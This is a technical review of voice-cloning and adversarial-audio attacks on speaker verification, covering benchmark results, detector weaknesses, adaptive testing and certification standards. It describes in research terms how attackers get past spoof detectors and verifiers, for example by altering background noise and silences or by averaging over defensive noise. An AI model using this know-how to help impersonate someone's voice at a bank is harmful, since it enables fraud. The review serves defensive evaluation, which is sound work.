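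The organisers' verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN model, had an EER of about 5% for ordinary impostors and much higher EERs for spoofs. Adding AASIST as a countermeasure lowered the a-DCF only from 0.687 to 0.681. The best complete system reached 0.076. Kurnaz and colleagues' jointly trained system later scored 0.196.

In the organisers' later review of 53 teams, *ASVspoof 5* (2026), many solutions performed well, but performance fell under adversarial attacks and neural compression.

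### Training on noise at 0, 10 and 20 dB

One entry is almost a direct test of whether training on fixed noise levels helps against spoofing. In *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, Ali, Subramani and Malik (2024) took a tenth of the official training files and made nine degraded copies of each. Five copies had added noise (babble, car, white, café and street), each at an SNR drawn from 0, 10 and 20 dB. The others had reverberation, MP3 compression, a changed sampling rate or a low-pass filter. They trained AASIST on the original files and the copies.

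The EER fell from 29.1% for the baseline to 25.3%, a modest gain. The detector still misclassified about a quarter of recordings, too many to be of much use. For clones from one synthesiser (attack A17), the EER was 14.9%. Adding Malafide to the same clones (A18) roughly doubled it to 30.2%, and adding both filters (A30) raised it to 41.2%.

The detector still performed poorly with noise. Its EER was 30.0% on attack A26, which consists of converted voices with real background noise from the original recordings. This surprised Ali and colleagues because they had trained the system on noise.

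Their results also show what happens when a filter and a phone codec act together, which the playback experiments left open:

| Minimum DCF | Uncompressed | Three narrowband phone codecs |
|---|---|---|
| Clones without a filter (A17) | 0.10 | 0.50–0.55 |
| The same clones with Malafide (A18) | 0.49 | 0.78–0.94 |

The phone codecs alone degraded the detector about as much as the filter alone. Together they raised its detection cost close to 1, the cost of accepting everything. So compression did not remove the filter's effect, at least in simulation. Testing the codecs only on unfiltered clones, and filtered clones only without codecs, would have missed the worst results.

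### A 2026 detector, by channel and by attack

Newer detectors are far better. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) built a verifier and a countermeasure on one large speech model pretrained on 4.5 million hours of audio. The countermeasure's EER on the telephone track is 3.60%, and the complete system's a-DCF is 0.092, which would have placed it second in 2024.

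The EER varies much more by attack than by codec condition. It ranges from 0.48% to 7.74% across the 16 attacks, a factor of 16, and from 2.88% to 4.48% across the seven codec conditions, a factor of 1.6.

The next table compares these results with Ali and colleagues' for 12 of the attacks. The comparison is inexact because the 2024 detector was tested on more kinds of compression.

| Source of the fake speech | Filter | 2024 detector | 2026 detector |
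|---|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS (A17) | None | 14.9% | 0.76% |
| ZMM-TTS (A18) | Malafide | 30.2% | 3.48% |
| ZMM-TTS (A30) | Both | 41.2% | 4.65% |
| ToucanTTS variant (A22) | None | 12.7% | 1.49% |
| ToucanTTS variant (A31) | Malacopula | 19.3% | 4.97% |
| DiffVC (A25) | None | 24.8% | 1.61% |
| DiffVC (A32) | Malacopula | 27.7% | 4.16% |
| Voice conversion with real noise (A26) | None | 30.0% | 0.88% |
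| Voice conversion with real noise (A27) | Malacopula | 23.8% | 4.16% |
| MaryTTS (A19) | None | 56.7% | 3.22% |
| YourTTS (A28) | None | 21.7% | 7.74% |
| XTTS (A29) | None | 6.7% | 0.48% |

Adding an adversarial filter multiplies the 2026 detector's error rate by 2.6 to 6.1. Malacopula has this effect even though it targets the verifier. However, the hardest attack is the publicly available version of YourTTS with no filter, so a test that used only adversarial filters would have missed it. *Spooftral* (Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) also found this attack the hardest for its detectors.

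Suppose a standard requires a laboratory to test one cloning tool over many channels. For this detector, the laboratory would find an average error rate of about 0.5% if it chose XTTS and nearly 8% if it chose YourTTS. Testing more codecs would not reveal this difference, and there is no obvious reason why testing more noise levels would.

The gap between attacks is probably wider in practice than in the table. Each attack's EER is measured at a threshold chosen for that attack, but a deployed detector uses one threshold for all of them. At the threshold that gives the overall EER of 3.60%, the detector rejects 3.60% of genuine recordings. It would have to reject 7.74% of them to accept only 7.74% of YourTTS clones. At the common threshold, it therefore accepts more than 7.74% of YourTTS clones and less than 0.48% of XTTS clones.

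Channel tests are still useful, however. Farhadipour and colleagues trained their detector on all seven codec conditions used in the evaluation, but the evaluation attacks were new to it, which partly explains the narrow range across codecs. Weizman and colleagues' detector, which adapts a model that processes both audio and text, had an EER of 0.41% on the 2019 edition and 6.46% on the 2021 telephone set, which is based on the same evaluation material after transmission by phone. This increase is also sixteenfold, but here the channel is the likely cause.

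So a channel can make a detector fail too. But as with traffic noise, a vendor can prepare for every codec on a published list, which it can't do for cloning tools that don't exist yet.

### Attacks on the cues that detectors rely on

A countermeasure can score well on a benchmark without relying much on the voice. If the fake recordings have unnaturally clean silences, for instance, a detector may learn to recognise those instead. Kassis and Hengartner tested for this problem in 14 countermeasures, using 474 clones of 48 people that they had picked by ear for quality from the 2019 edition. They altered cues that have little to do with who is speaking, without querying the countermeasures or knowing how they worked.

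Before the changes, each countermeasure accepted between 1.9% and 4.0% of the clones. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 11.6% to 65.8%. AASIST went from 2.3% to 24.9%. A detector based on wav2vec, a large pre-trained speech model, had the lowest rate, 11.6%, and its developers had also trained it with added noise. However, it accepted 55 clones, while RawGAT-ST, a smaller detector, accepted 57. On this evidence, noise training gave little extra protection.

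They also estimated how often an attacker would get past a complete system that checks the voice, the words and signs of spoofing. The highest success rate, which the paper features prominently, was 99% within six attempts. This figure was calculated by treating attempts as independent, rather than measured over six real attempts. The success rate for a single attempt against that system was about 57%, and it would stay the same over six attempts if each victim's clone either always passed or always failed. Kamel and Sood (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, also criticise the cumulative figure as not descriptive enough.

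Kassis and Hengartner say in their text that the best result for a defender was an attack success rate of 8.1% within three attempts, but their table contains a lower one of 4.9%. With the wav2vec detector, the attacker's success rate within six attempts ranged from 16% to 43%, depending on the verifier.

The same study partly fills the gap on telephone calls. The researchers sent all 474 clones over the phone network to a cloud call centre and passed the received audio to the eight countermeasures that could handle phone speech. The wav2vec detector accepted 1.5% of the ordinary clones and 6.0% of the altered ones. The other seven accepted 8–14% of the ordinary clones and 22–57% of the altered ones. A computer placed the calls, so the audio was not played through a loudspeaker.

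Kassis and Hengartner tested no commercial countermeasures because the vendors they approached did not reply. Amazon's voice service, one of the verifiers in the study, had no countermeasure at the time. Amazon added one after hearing of the results, and the researchers left testing it to later work.

Another attack from 2023, SiFDetectCracker, changed only the background noise and the silent parts of fake recordings. According to Kamel and Sood, it succeeded 82.2% of the time on average against several detectors, including RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST. Leaving out either kind of change made it much less effective, and audio made for one detector seldom fooled another with a different design. The tests did not include systems that also have a verifier. The result is still evidence against treating background noise as a neutral test condition, since the noise was part of the attack.

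### How far newer detectors have answered

The ASVspoof 5 organisers removed the silences at the start and end of the evaluation recordings. They also reduced differences in loudness and length between genuine and fake speech. A detector that relied on those cues should now score badly, which may partly explain the sharp drop in AASIST's performance.

The 2026 detector's result on A26 is also encouraging. Its error rate on these clones, which carry real background noise, is 0.88%, compared with 30.0% for the 2024 detector. It evidently rarely, if ever, treats natural noise as a sign of a live speaker.

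But this evidence is indirect, because neither Farhadipour and colleagues nor Weizman and colleagues report running the 2023 attacks on their detectors. Kamel and Sood also report high success rates for their own newer attack, which uses the target's responses to improve each clone. The old shortcuts seem to matter less than they did, but it is too early to call the problem solved.

### What a fixed set of attacks can establish

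A public benchmark is very good at comparing systems. It exposed AASIST's weakness within one challenge, and it shows a buyer that one detector has a seventh of another's error rate on the same kinds of attack. It can also test whether a detector generalises beyond the tools in its training data, which PCAC's noise test cannot do.

Weizman and colleagues report an EER of 4.25% for their detector, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.20% to 4.31%, but that interval applies only to these 16 attacks. For a claim about cloning tools in general, the sample size is closer to 16 than to 542,086. Even if a detector stopped all 16 attacks, up to 17% of all tools could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the 16 are an independent random sample of tools, which is generous because many of them are related.

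Error rates also depend on the benchmark. Farhadipour and colleagues' design had an EER of 0.03% on SpoofCeleb, a collection of fakes from 23 synthesis systems, which is 120 times lower than its EER on ASVspoof 5. A vendor free to choose between the two could report only the SpoofCeleb result.

The larger limitation is that stored recordings can't be adapted to the system under test. The attackers in ASVspoof 5 tuned their clones against stand-ins such as AASIST and RawNet2, before the 2026 detector existed. Its 3.48% error rate on A18 therefore measures how well an attack prepared on older models transfers to a new one. An attacker who could query the new detector, or who had a copy of it, could compute a filter for that detector instead. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often such an attack would succeed. It gives a lower bound on the system's weakness, since an attacker can always use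 the clones that already work.

Publishing a benchmark also makes it less useful over time. During the challenge's final phase, each team could submit only one set of scores for the whole evaluation set. Wang and colleagues released the recordings in December 2024, so developers can now check every change to a detector against them. This can make results look better than they are, even without cheating, because developers keep the designs that score well.

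The organisers withhold the tools and protocols for generating the attacks, though researchers can ask for access. This is a reasonable precaution, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that partly undisclosed attack methods can make results harder to reproduce. Withholding them also leaves a laboratory with English audiobook passages and no simple way to make equivalent attacks in another language.

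A banking app of the kind PCAC covers would reject nearly all of these recordings, genuine and fake, because the speakers don't say the requested digits. The laboratory could use the benchmark only if the vendor gave it access to the verifier and the countermeasure, so that it could test them separately from the rest of the app.

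## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker, unlike the teams that made the ASVspoof 5 attacks, learns how the defence works and then designs audio to get past it.

Most defences against adversarial perturbations rely on a little noise, echo or compression to ruin the perturbation while leaving the speaker recognisable. As with playback, this may not work if the attacker has designed the perturbation to survive such changes.

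### Adding noise and removing it

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests two opposite ways of disrupting FakeBob. One adds faint random noise to every recording before the verifier scores it. The other is meant to filter out the perturbation as if it were a faint hiss. The table gives averages for two enrolled speakers on an older type of verifier.

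| | No defence | Denoising | Adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 56% | 5.2% |
| Average number of search steps | 23 | 23 | 605 |
| EER without an attack | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

If the system adds fresh noise to each submission, the scores that the FakeBob attack compares vary at random, so the attacker can't easily tell which change helped. FakeBob also stops as soon as one version passes, and that pass may have been luck. When Chang and colleagues submitted each finished file 100 times, it passed about five times on average.

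The 5.2% is therefore the success rate for a single submission. An attacker who submits the same file five times gets new noise each time, so the chance of at least one success could be as high as 23%. The experiment was small, with 20 attacks on each of the two speakers.

FakeBob included no step to cancel the noise that the defence adds. An attacker with a copy of the verifier can average the score over many noise draws before choosing each change. The defence also scores only one noisy copy per login, so it lacks the guarantee that randomized smoothing gets from scoring thousands of copies.

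### Many defences on one platform

*SEC4SR* (2021) introduced a platform for comparing defences under the same conditions and used it to test 23 defences against 15 attacks. Most defences that transform the audio became less effective when the attacker adapted, but some appeared to become more effective. Testers should be suspicious of these improvements. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so an adapted attack that does worse than the ordinary one was poorly adapted.

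*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 transformations against seven attacks using SpeakerGuard, a later platform that covers much of the same ground. The paper's first model picked the speaker from ten enrolled people, and an attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer. The percentages are therefore better for comparing defences than for estimating a bank's risk.

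Without a defence, the strongest attacks reduced the model's accuracy from 99.8% to 0%. Adding noise raised accuracy to 81.2% against one of these attacks but lowered it to 89.2% on ordinary recordings. The defence became ineffective when the attacker averaged over the noise, but it still worked against two of the three attacks in which the attacker can only submit audio and observe the response. The same product could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the tester gives the attacker a copy of the model.

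The results for speech compression were less clear. An attacker with full knowledge needs to calculate how small changes to the audio affect the score, and the rounding steps in MP3 and AAC make this difficult. A common workaround is to assume, for that calculation only, that compression leaves the audio unchanged. This approximation was accurate enough to defeat compression with a variable bit rate, but it worked poorly with a constant one. Against constant-rate AAC, one attack needed a perturbation about ten times larger in amplitude than against the undefended model. The larger perturbation, at an SNR of 32.7 dB, was still quieter than those in Sankala and colleagues' attack. Chen and colleagues think a better approximation might defeat constant-rate compression too.

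Adversarial training changes the model instead of the audio. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. The SpeakerGuard team trained a second model this way, which recognises 251 speakers. They also combined adversarial training with their own defence, feature compression, which uses a partly random method to group similar short frames of speech and replaces each group with its average. The table gives the share of recordings that the model identified correctly.

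| Defence | No attack | First adaptive attack | Strengthened attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 0% | – |
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training and feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% | 60.6% |

The last two columns cover the same defences, but for the final column the team used 1,000 of the recordings and tuned the attack until further effort made no difference. This reduced the advantage of adding feature compression from 31.7 percentage points to 13.6. A tester who stopped after the first adaptive attack would have greatly overestimated that advantage.

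Feature compression still raised the number of model evaluations the attack needed per recording from 100 to 27,500. An attacker could not make that many login attempts at a bank, but one with a copy of the model could run the evaluations on their own computer.

Other combinations lowered accuracy. Adding median smoothing to adversarial training, for example, reduced it from 53.8% to 44.1% under the first adaptive attack. Adversarial training gave no protection against Kenansville, which alters speech with signal processing instead of an optimised perturbation. Accuracy under that attack was 0.03% with or without the training.

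### Checking whether the score is stable

A detector can also disturb a recording on purpose and measure how much the score changes. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, compress and rebuild each recording with a neural codec, a neural network trained to store audio in very little space. If the verifier gives the original a score of s and the rebuilt version a score of s′, the detector flags the recording when

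|s − s′| > τ

The threshold τ comes from genuine recordings alone, so the developer needs no examples of attacks.

Detection depends heavily on the codec. With τ set to flag 0.1% of genuine recordings, the detection rate for medium-sized perturbations was 14.9% with one codec and about 96% with the best. One version of the best codec caught 98.3% of the largest perturbations but only 83.3% of the smallest. Even the smallest raised the undefended verifier's EER from 2.9% to 74%.

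The attacks in this study targeted the verifier and took no account of the codec. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that keeps the score high both before and after compression. This may be easier with a neural codec than with MP3, because attackers already have good methods for computing gradients through neural networks.

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested their detector against an adaptive attacker. The detector makes several variants of each recording by adding noise or echo, compressing it, rounding its values, and deleting short segments or narrow frequency bands. A small classifier, trained only on genuine speech, then checks whether the speaker-recognition scores vary too much across the variants.

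The paper's main result is 98.7% "robust accuracy" on adversarial samples, which also counts attacks that the detector missed but the speaker recognition system resisted. In the speaker verification tests, the detector caught 87.8% of attacks, and the overall attack success rate fell from 83.4% to 2.4%. This is an excellent result against attackers who don't know about the detector. But the detector also flagged 5.7% of genuine recordings, nearly twice the 3.0% that PCAC allows a whole system to reject in quiet conditions.

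The team also played the attacks to phones in a six-by-seven-metre room. With 60 dB of white noise in the background, the systems resisted at least 95% of attacks even without the detector. The attackers had not prepared the audio for playback or noise, so someone who tested only the system with the detector could have credited the detector for stopping attacks that failed because of the noise.

In the adaptive test, the attacker optimised each perturbation to keep the target's score high under all six kinds of distortion. The attack's success rate rose as the team allowed louder perturbations, reaching about 75% when the SNR fell below 15 dB.

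The paper's worst-case accuracy of 84% is for quieter perturbations. Wang and colleagues asked 31 volunteers to pick out attacks by ear, and 84% is the accuracy at the loudness where the detector and the listeners did equally well. They argue that people would notice anything louder. That is reasonable if a call-centre agent is listening, but nobody is listening on an automated phone line, so the relevant worst case there is 25% or lower.

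In a preliminary experiment for the same study, the team tried 15 distortions separately against adapted attacks. With seven of them, including smoothing, the attacks' scores became more stable than those of genuine speech. A detector that relied on one of these seven would tend to flag customers and let attackers through. Adding noise was among the few distortions that remained useful.

### AdvSV and its successor

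These studies all used different attack recordings, so their detectors are hard to compare. In *ADVSV*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a shared collection of over-the-air attacks with 314,496 recordings. They attacked four verifiers, played the audio through three loudspeakers costing about $50, $90 and $300, and recorded it on three phones costing between $310 and $900. The loudspeaker and phone were 30 cm apart in a soundproof studio.

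When the attacker had full knowledge of ECAPA-TDNN, at least 99.7% of attacks on it succeeded after playback. Attacks computed on three of the verifiers and played to the fourth succeeded 46–84% of the time, depending on the verifier and the devices. Transfer was much weaker in earlier tests, which used faint perturbations computed on a single model, so keeping a model secret may protect a bank less than those tests suggested. However, all four AdvSV verifiers were trained on the same public speech collection, and a bank's private model may differ from them more than they differ from each other.

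AdvSV's baseline detector had an EER of about 3% when the attacks had been played through a loudspeaker but the genuine speech used in training had not. Training it on genuine speech that had also been played through a loudspeaker raised the EER to about 34%. On attacks submitted as files, the EER was 67–70%, worse than guessing. The detector had mostly learned to recognise playback, which helps against replay but not against injection.

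The 34% is also an average of very different results. For one attack method, the EER was 2.3% with the mid-priced loudspeaker and the more expensive Android phone, but 47.7% with the cheapest loudspeaker and phone.

Wang, Lei and colleagues expanded the collection in 2025 to 629,735 attack recordings, based on 5,669 speakers. They kept the same studio and range of devices, and added attacks prepared with their learned model of playback. After playback, attacks computed on three other verifiers succeeded against ECAPA-TDNN 75.8% of the time with this preparation, compared with 57.8% without it.

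Their new detector learns only from genuine speech, so every attack in the test is unfamiliar to it. It had an EER of 11.2%, versus 19.8% for an earlier detector based on score changes. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook recordings but 19.9% of genuine recordings from VoxCeleb2, which come from YouTube and include background noise. The paper calls these figures the FAR, but they measure how often the detector flagged genuine speech as an attack. The developers had used other VoxCeleb2 recordings to adapt the detector. A simpler version without that adaptation flagged 65.7% of the genuine VoxCeleb2 test recordings.

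Genuine calls from bank customers on the street resemble the noisy recordings more than they resemble audiobooks, so this detector would probably flag too many of them. Some of its success may also come from detecting playback, since about 93% of the attacks in the collection had been played through a loudspeaker and the genuine test speech apparently had not. The team did not build any attacks designed to evade the detector.

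### A procedure for adaptive tests

A low attack success rate can mean a strong defence or a weak attack. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, proposes separate criteria for judging each. The experiments above support a procedure along these lines:

1. State what the attacker knows and how much they can do. The budget should separate submissions to the live system from work on a copy.
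2. Rebuild each attack for the defence, and increase the effort until the success rate levels off. Run the ordinary attacks as well, and report whichever does better.
3. Keep some attacks, speakers, devices and noise recordings from the vendor, and draw test conditions at random from a wide range. This does little to hinder attackers, but it prevents the vendor from tuning the product to 20, 10 and 0 dB.
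4. Report the worst condition beside the average. Each condition needs enough trials of its own, or the worst result may be due to chance.
5. Measure false rejects and attack success at the same threshold, with every defence switched on.

Chang and colleagues followed the last rule by running their attacks at the threshold that gave each defended system its EER. Without this rule, a vendor could measure customer refusals at a lenient threshold and attacks at a strict one.

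### Objections to adaptive testing

A regulator might object that such a test measures the tester's skill as much as the product's robustness. The compression results support this objection, since a more skilful team might have broken the constant-rate codecs. Skill doesn't always mean designing elaborate attacks. The SpeakerGuard team designed an attack specifically for feature compression, and it did worse than simply averaging over the randomness.

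A minimum set of attacks would reduce the differences between laboratories' results. Every laboratory would have to average over any randomness in the defence and try to approximate any step that blocks the gradient calculation. Each laboratory should also show that every attack works on the undefended system, and that success against the defended system rises as the attack is allowed to get louder. If success doesn't rise, the attack code may be faulty. Vendors will prepare for the published attacks, so laboratories need to hold some back.

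A fixed effort budget would also help. If the rules allow, for example, 20 days of expert work and a set amount of computing, a pass means that this team could not break the product with those resources. Laboratories already do something similar when they rate an attack's difficulty by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. A budget lets a buyer compare the effort behind two certificates, although the experts' skill may still differ.

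Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat, especially with real loudspeakers. In AdvSV, one attack method succeeded against the same verifier between 17% and 32% of the time, depending on which of nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone was used. Two careful laboratories could easily disagree by that much. SEC4SR's project page, *a SECurity evaluation platform FOR Speaker Recognition*, offers its code and attack recordings for others to use. However, a laboratory that takes recordings made to defeat one product and plays them to another is testing only whether the attacks transfer. The parts worth standardising are the code, the starting recordings and the budget. Laboratories could also run the whole procedure on a shared reference system to see whether any of them is consistently worse at finding attacks.

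The most serious objection is probably that results go out of date. Wang and colleagues tested WaveGuard, an earlier detector, alongside FraudWhistler. WaveGuard's robust accuracy was over 90% against three well-known attacks but below 80% against two more advanced ones. A certificate based on the first three would have become misleading once the other two appeared.

The obvious answer is to retest periodically, by putting an expiry date on each certificate and requiring a new test whenever the vendor changes the model or its defences. Laboratories can reuse the code for old attacks, so most of the new work is adding recent ones. But even annual retesting could leave a product exposed for most of a year after someone publishes a successful attack, so the certifier also needs the power to order an early retest.

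## Laboratory certification against spoofing

Vendors pay laboratories to attack their voice products, and a vendor whose product passes can show customers a letter or certificate. These tests generally take their methods from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. The standard covers how to run the attacks, count the errors and report them. It does not specify which attacks to use or how many may succeed, so two products that both "comply" may have been tested against very different attacks.

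### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers

ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines two error rates for the countermeasure and one for the whole system. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the countermeasure classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that the whole system accepts as the target person.

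Suppose a laboratory plays 100 cloned recordings. The countermeasure passes ten, and the verifier matches six of those to the customer, so the APCER is 10% and the IAPAR is 6%. If either component can refuse a user, the IAPAR can't be higher than the APCER for the same attacks.

A product can stop every attack in the test by refusing everybody. The 2023 edition therefore adds a combined figure, the IAPAR plus the FRR at the same threshold. A product that refuses everybody has a combined figure of 100%, the same as one that accepts every attack and every customer.

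Laboratories calculate the APCER and IAPAR separately for each type of attack, which ISO calls a "species". Attacks of one type share a production method but copy different people. ISO gives an example with ten types, each tried 100 times. One system stops every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another system detects 85% of the attacks of each type. The first system has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type will always get in. ISO therefore also defines a figure for the most successful type at a given level of difficulty.

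ISO acknowledges that error rates from one set of attacks don't carry over to another, and that a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. For fingerprints alone, a tester could define tens of thousands of types of fake by varying the material, thickness and moisture. An APCER above zero proves only that the attack can work, since a more skilful tester might succeed more often.

ISO considers it reasonable to assume that an attacker always uses the highest-quality copy possible. This supports PCAC's choice to record its attacks in quiet rooms, although the cleanest copy of a voice isn't always the most dangerous.

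The standard has no pass mark, so no product can be "ISO certified" against spoofing. According to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which oversees the laboratory's accreditation, forbids vendors to claim such certification. They may say only that a laboratory tested their product in conformance with the standard.

The "levels" in vendors' announcements come from work that the biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers and Elaine Newton did for a NIST document, as Schuckers explains in Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD standards in competition against spoof attacks, not each other*. The FIDO Alliance then adopted the levels, and iBeta uses a similar idea.

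The ISO standard also excludes attacks made anywhere other than at the capture device, and any assessment of overall system security. A laboratory can therefore follow the standard without checking whether an attacker could inject an audio file, or phone the help desk and have the voice check switched off.

### Two voice tests at iBeta

In September 2025, iBeta spent two weeks testing a voice product from the vendor Youverse on a Xiaomi phone and an iPhone. The testers alternated one genuine attempt with three attacks. They continued until they had made 150 attacks and 50 genuine attempts for each type of attack, or until eight hours had passed. Each phone received 900 attacks, which implies six types at 150 attacks each. iBeta (2025) reports that none of the 1,800 attacks succeeded, so the APCER was 0%.

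This is good evidence of resistance to simple attacks. A product that accepted one attack in a thousand would have had only a 17% chance of rejecting all 1,800. The test subjects were also willing to supply high-quality recordings, which many real attackers would struggle to get.

None of the 150 attacks of each type succeeded on either phone, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/150, or 2%, on the success rate for each type on each phone. Both phones used the same server software. If the server does all the spoof detection and the phone makes no difference, combining the results from both phones lowers this limit to 1%.

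Both figures assume that the attacks are independent. iBeta's 2022 guide lists ten subjects for a test of this kind, which would mean 15 attacks of each type per person. In the extreme case where each person's voice can be copied either always or never, the test has effectively only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%.

These limits apply only to the six types of attack tested. Even if those six were a random sample of all simple attack types, up to 39% of simple types could still work, at 95% confidence. The sample is not random, because iBeta chooses attacks that it considers relevant to the product. Vendors have no say in the choice, so they cannot pick easy ones.

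The letter includes the APCER, but the BPCER appears only in the final report, so a reader can't tell how many genuine users the product rejected. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, a public list of results, includes the BPCER limit but not each product's BPCER. Schuckers advises buyers to ask for the full report, in case the product passed only because the vendor had set it to reject too many genuine users.

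The letter also gives no IAPAR, because iBeta tested only whether the product could tell live speech from fake. An adversarial perturbation aimed at the verifier would have counted as a success only if it also passed the liveness check.

The year before, iBeta tested Voice Shield, a spoof detector from the Spanish company Veridas. Borgstrom (2024), iBeta's director of biometrics, reports 900 attacks on one iPhone and again an APCER of 0%. The testers reached the detector through the messaging app Telegram. They tested version 0.1.0 with a server component whose version number ended in "rc3", which usually marks a release candidate. A letter covers only the version tested, so a bank that buys a later release must find out what changed.

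This Level 1 test did not cover synthetic voices, according to Biometric Update's *Veridas voice biometrics confirmed compliant with ISO PAD standard in iBeta test*. The testers played recordings of real voices through a loudspeaker. Veridas says its product can also detect synthetic voices, but this test provides no evidence for that. A customer who reads that a voice product passed an independent spoofing test in December 2024 would probably assume that the test included cloned voices.

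Neither letter mentions background noise, so a buyer can't tell from them whether these products make more errors in noisy places.

### FIDO's pass marks

The FIDO Alliance tests the verifier and the countermeasure together and sets its own limits. Version 4.1 of its requirements, from January 2025, requires attack tests with 15 subjects. The laboratory chooses 14 types of attack and makes ten attempts per subject with each.

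| | iBeta Level 1, liveness only | iBeta Level 1, full system | iBeta Level 2, liveness only | FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Types of attack | 6 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Attacks per type | 150 | 60 | 150 | 150 |
| Total attacks | 900 | 360 | 750 | 2,100 |
| Successes allowed | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% or 15% of each type |

The iBeta figures come from its 2022 guide. iBeta calls FIDO's certification more rigorous than its own, even though iBeta's limit is 0% and FIDO's is 7%. FIDO always includes harder attacks and also measures ordinary accuracy. A product that stops every replayed recording but accepts 10% of good voice clones would pass iBeta's Level 1 and fail FIDO's limit.

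FIDO accounts for sampling error in its accuracy tests but not in its attack tests. For the FAR, the upper confidence bound must be below the limit, which is 0.01% with 245 subjects, or 1% with 25 subjects if the vendor also supplies its own evidence for 0.01%. The document's table and text disagree about which certification levels require the 245-subject test. For the IAPAR, only the measured rate has to meet the limit. A product that accepts 10 of 150 attacks meets the 7% limit, although the 95% upper bound is about 11%. A product that accepts 22 meets the 15% limit, with an upper bound of about 20%.

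These rates apply to one login transaction. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five transactions before it switches to another method, such as a PIN. If each transaction has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker gets in about 30% of the time, and if the chance is 15%, about 56% of the time. Such a product may be acceptable on a phone that the attacker would first have to steal, but would be a poor fit for a bank's telephone line.

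FIDO doesn't require a laboratory to test every environment that might cause more false rejects. But if a product changes its threshold in noisy places, the laboratory must test that setting too. Otherwise, a vendor could get a certificate for the strict setting, and an attacker could play noise to trigger the lenient one.

### Where voice cloning ranks

FIDO sorts attacks into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they need. Laboratories test only the first two.

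| Level | Effort | Voice attacks | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, a layman, standard equipment | Recordings of any words, replayed with ordinary equipment | Six types |
| B | Up to a week, a proficient attacker, sometimes specialised equipment | Recordings of the passphrase, spliced recordings, high-quality recordings, readily available voice synthesisers | Eight types |
| C | More than a week, experts, specialised or custom equipment | Sophisticated voice synthesisers | None |

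The document puts mimicry at B in its summary but at C in its detailed list, so it is unclear whether laboratories should test mimicry.

Level B includes inexpensive synthesisers that learn a voice from short recordings and can then say any words. Unlike the Level 1 test that Veridas passed, FIDO certification can therefore cover voice cloning, but it doesn't have to. Each model of recorder or loudspeaker counts as a separate type, so a laboratory could in principle fill all eight Level B places with recordings. This is less likely because FIDO's staff have to approve the selection.

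The ranking no longer fits current tools well. FIDO describes a Level C synthesiser as one built from the speech of many people and then tuned to one person, and says it needs long, high-quality recordings. Many current cloning tools also learn from large numbers of speakers, but they need very little speech from the target. Such a tool resembles Level C in how it is built, but the effort it takes puts it at Level B or even A.

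FIDO already treats faces differently from voices. It classes a video made by animating a single photograph with a cheap, readily available tool as Level A, but a voice cloned from a short recording with a similar tool as Level B.

Moving cheap cloning tools from level B to level A would change little, because the same IAPAR limit applies to both. The boundary between levels B and C matters much more, because laboratories don't test attacks above level B. A vendor could argue that a free tool is "sophisticated" because of how it works, and so keep one of the most realistic attacks out of the test. FIDO expects to revise the levels as attacks become easier. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, still places easy voice synthesis at level B and sophisticated synthesis at level C.

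### Where adversarial audio would fit

FIDO's list of voice attacks doesn't include adversarial perturbations. A laboratory could still add them, because four of the eight Level B types have to be tailored to the product's technology. FIDO also counts any alteration of a recording as a new type.

An attack moves up to Level C if any one part of it needs an expert or more than a week. Computing a perturbation for an unfamiliar verifier could easily require both, which would put the attack outside the test.

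The other obstacle is the check that each fake is good enough to use. One method FIDO suggests is to see whether the fake passes a different biometric system that has no active countermeasure. This is a reasonable check for a clone, but Chen and colleagues found that many perturbations work only on the model they target. The laboratory might therefore discard a perturbation that would have fooled the product. FIDO allows other methods, and the laboratory would need one that uses the product's own verifier to check perturbations.

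### Rating an attack by the effort it takes

The idea behind these levels comes from Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Its evaluators rate an attack by its "attack potential", a measure of the knowledge, skill, resources and motivation the attacker needs. ISO/IEC 19989 applies the framework to biometrics, with one part on recognition performance and another on presentation attacks.

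For biometrics, FIDO draws on a scheme from the European research project BEAT. It has six factors, which the evaluator scores once for finding the attack and again for carrying it out. Take the "master voices" of Marras and colleagues, which match many strangers without a sample of anyone's speech. A plausible rating would look like this:

| Factor | Finding the master voice | Using it |
|---|---|---|
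| Time | Up to a month | Less than a day |
| Expertise | Expert | Layman |
| Knowledge of the product | Sensitive, if it takes a copy of the model | Public |
| Access to the product | Moderate | Easy |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard |
| Access to the victim's voice | Not needed | Not needed |

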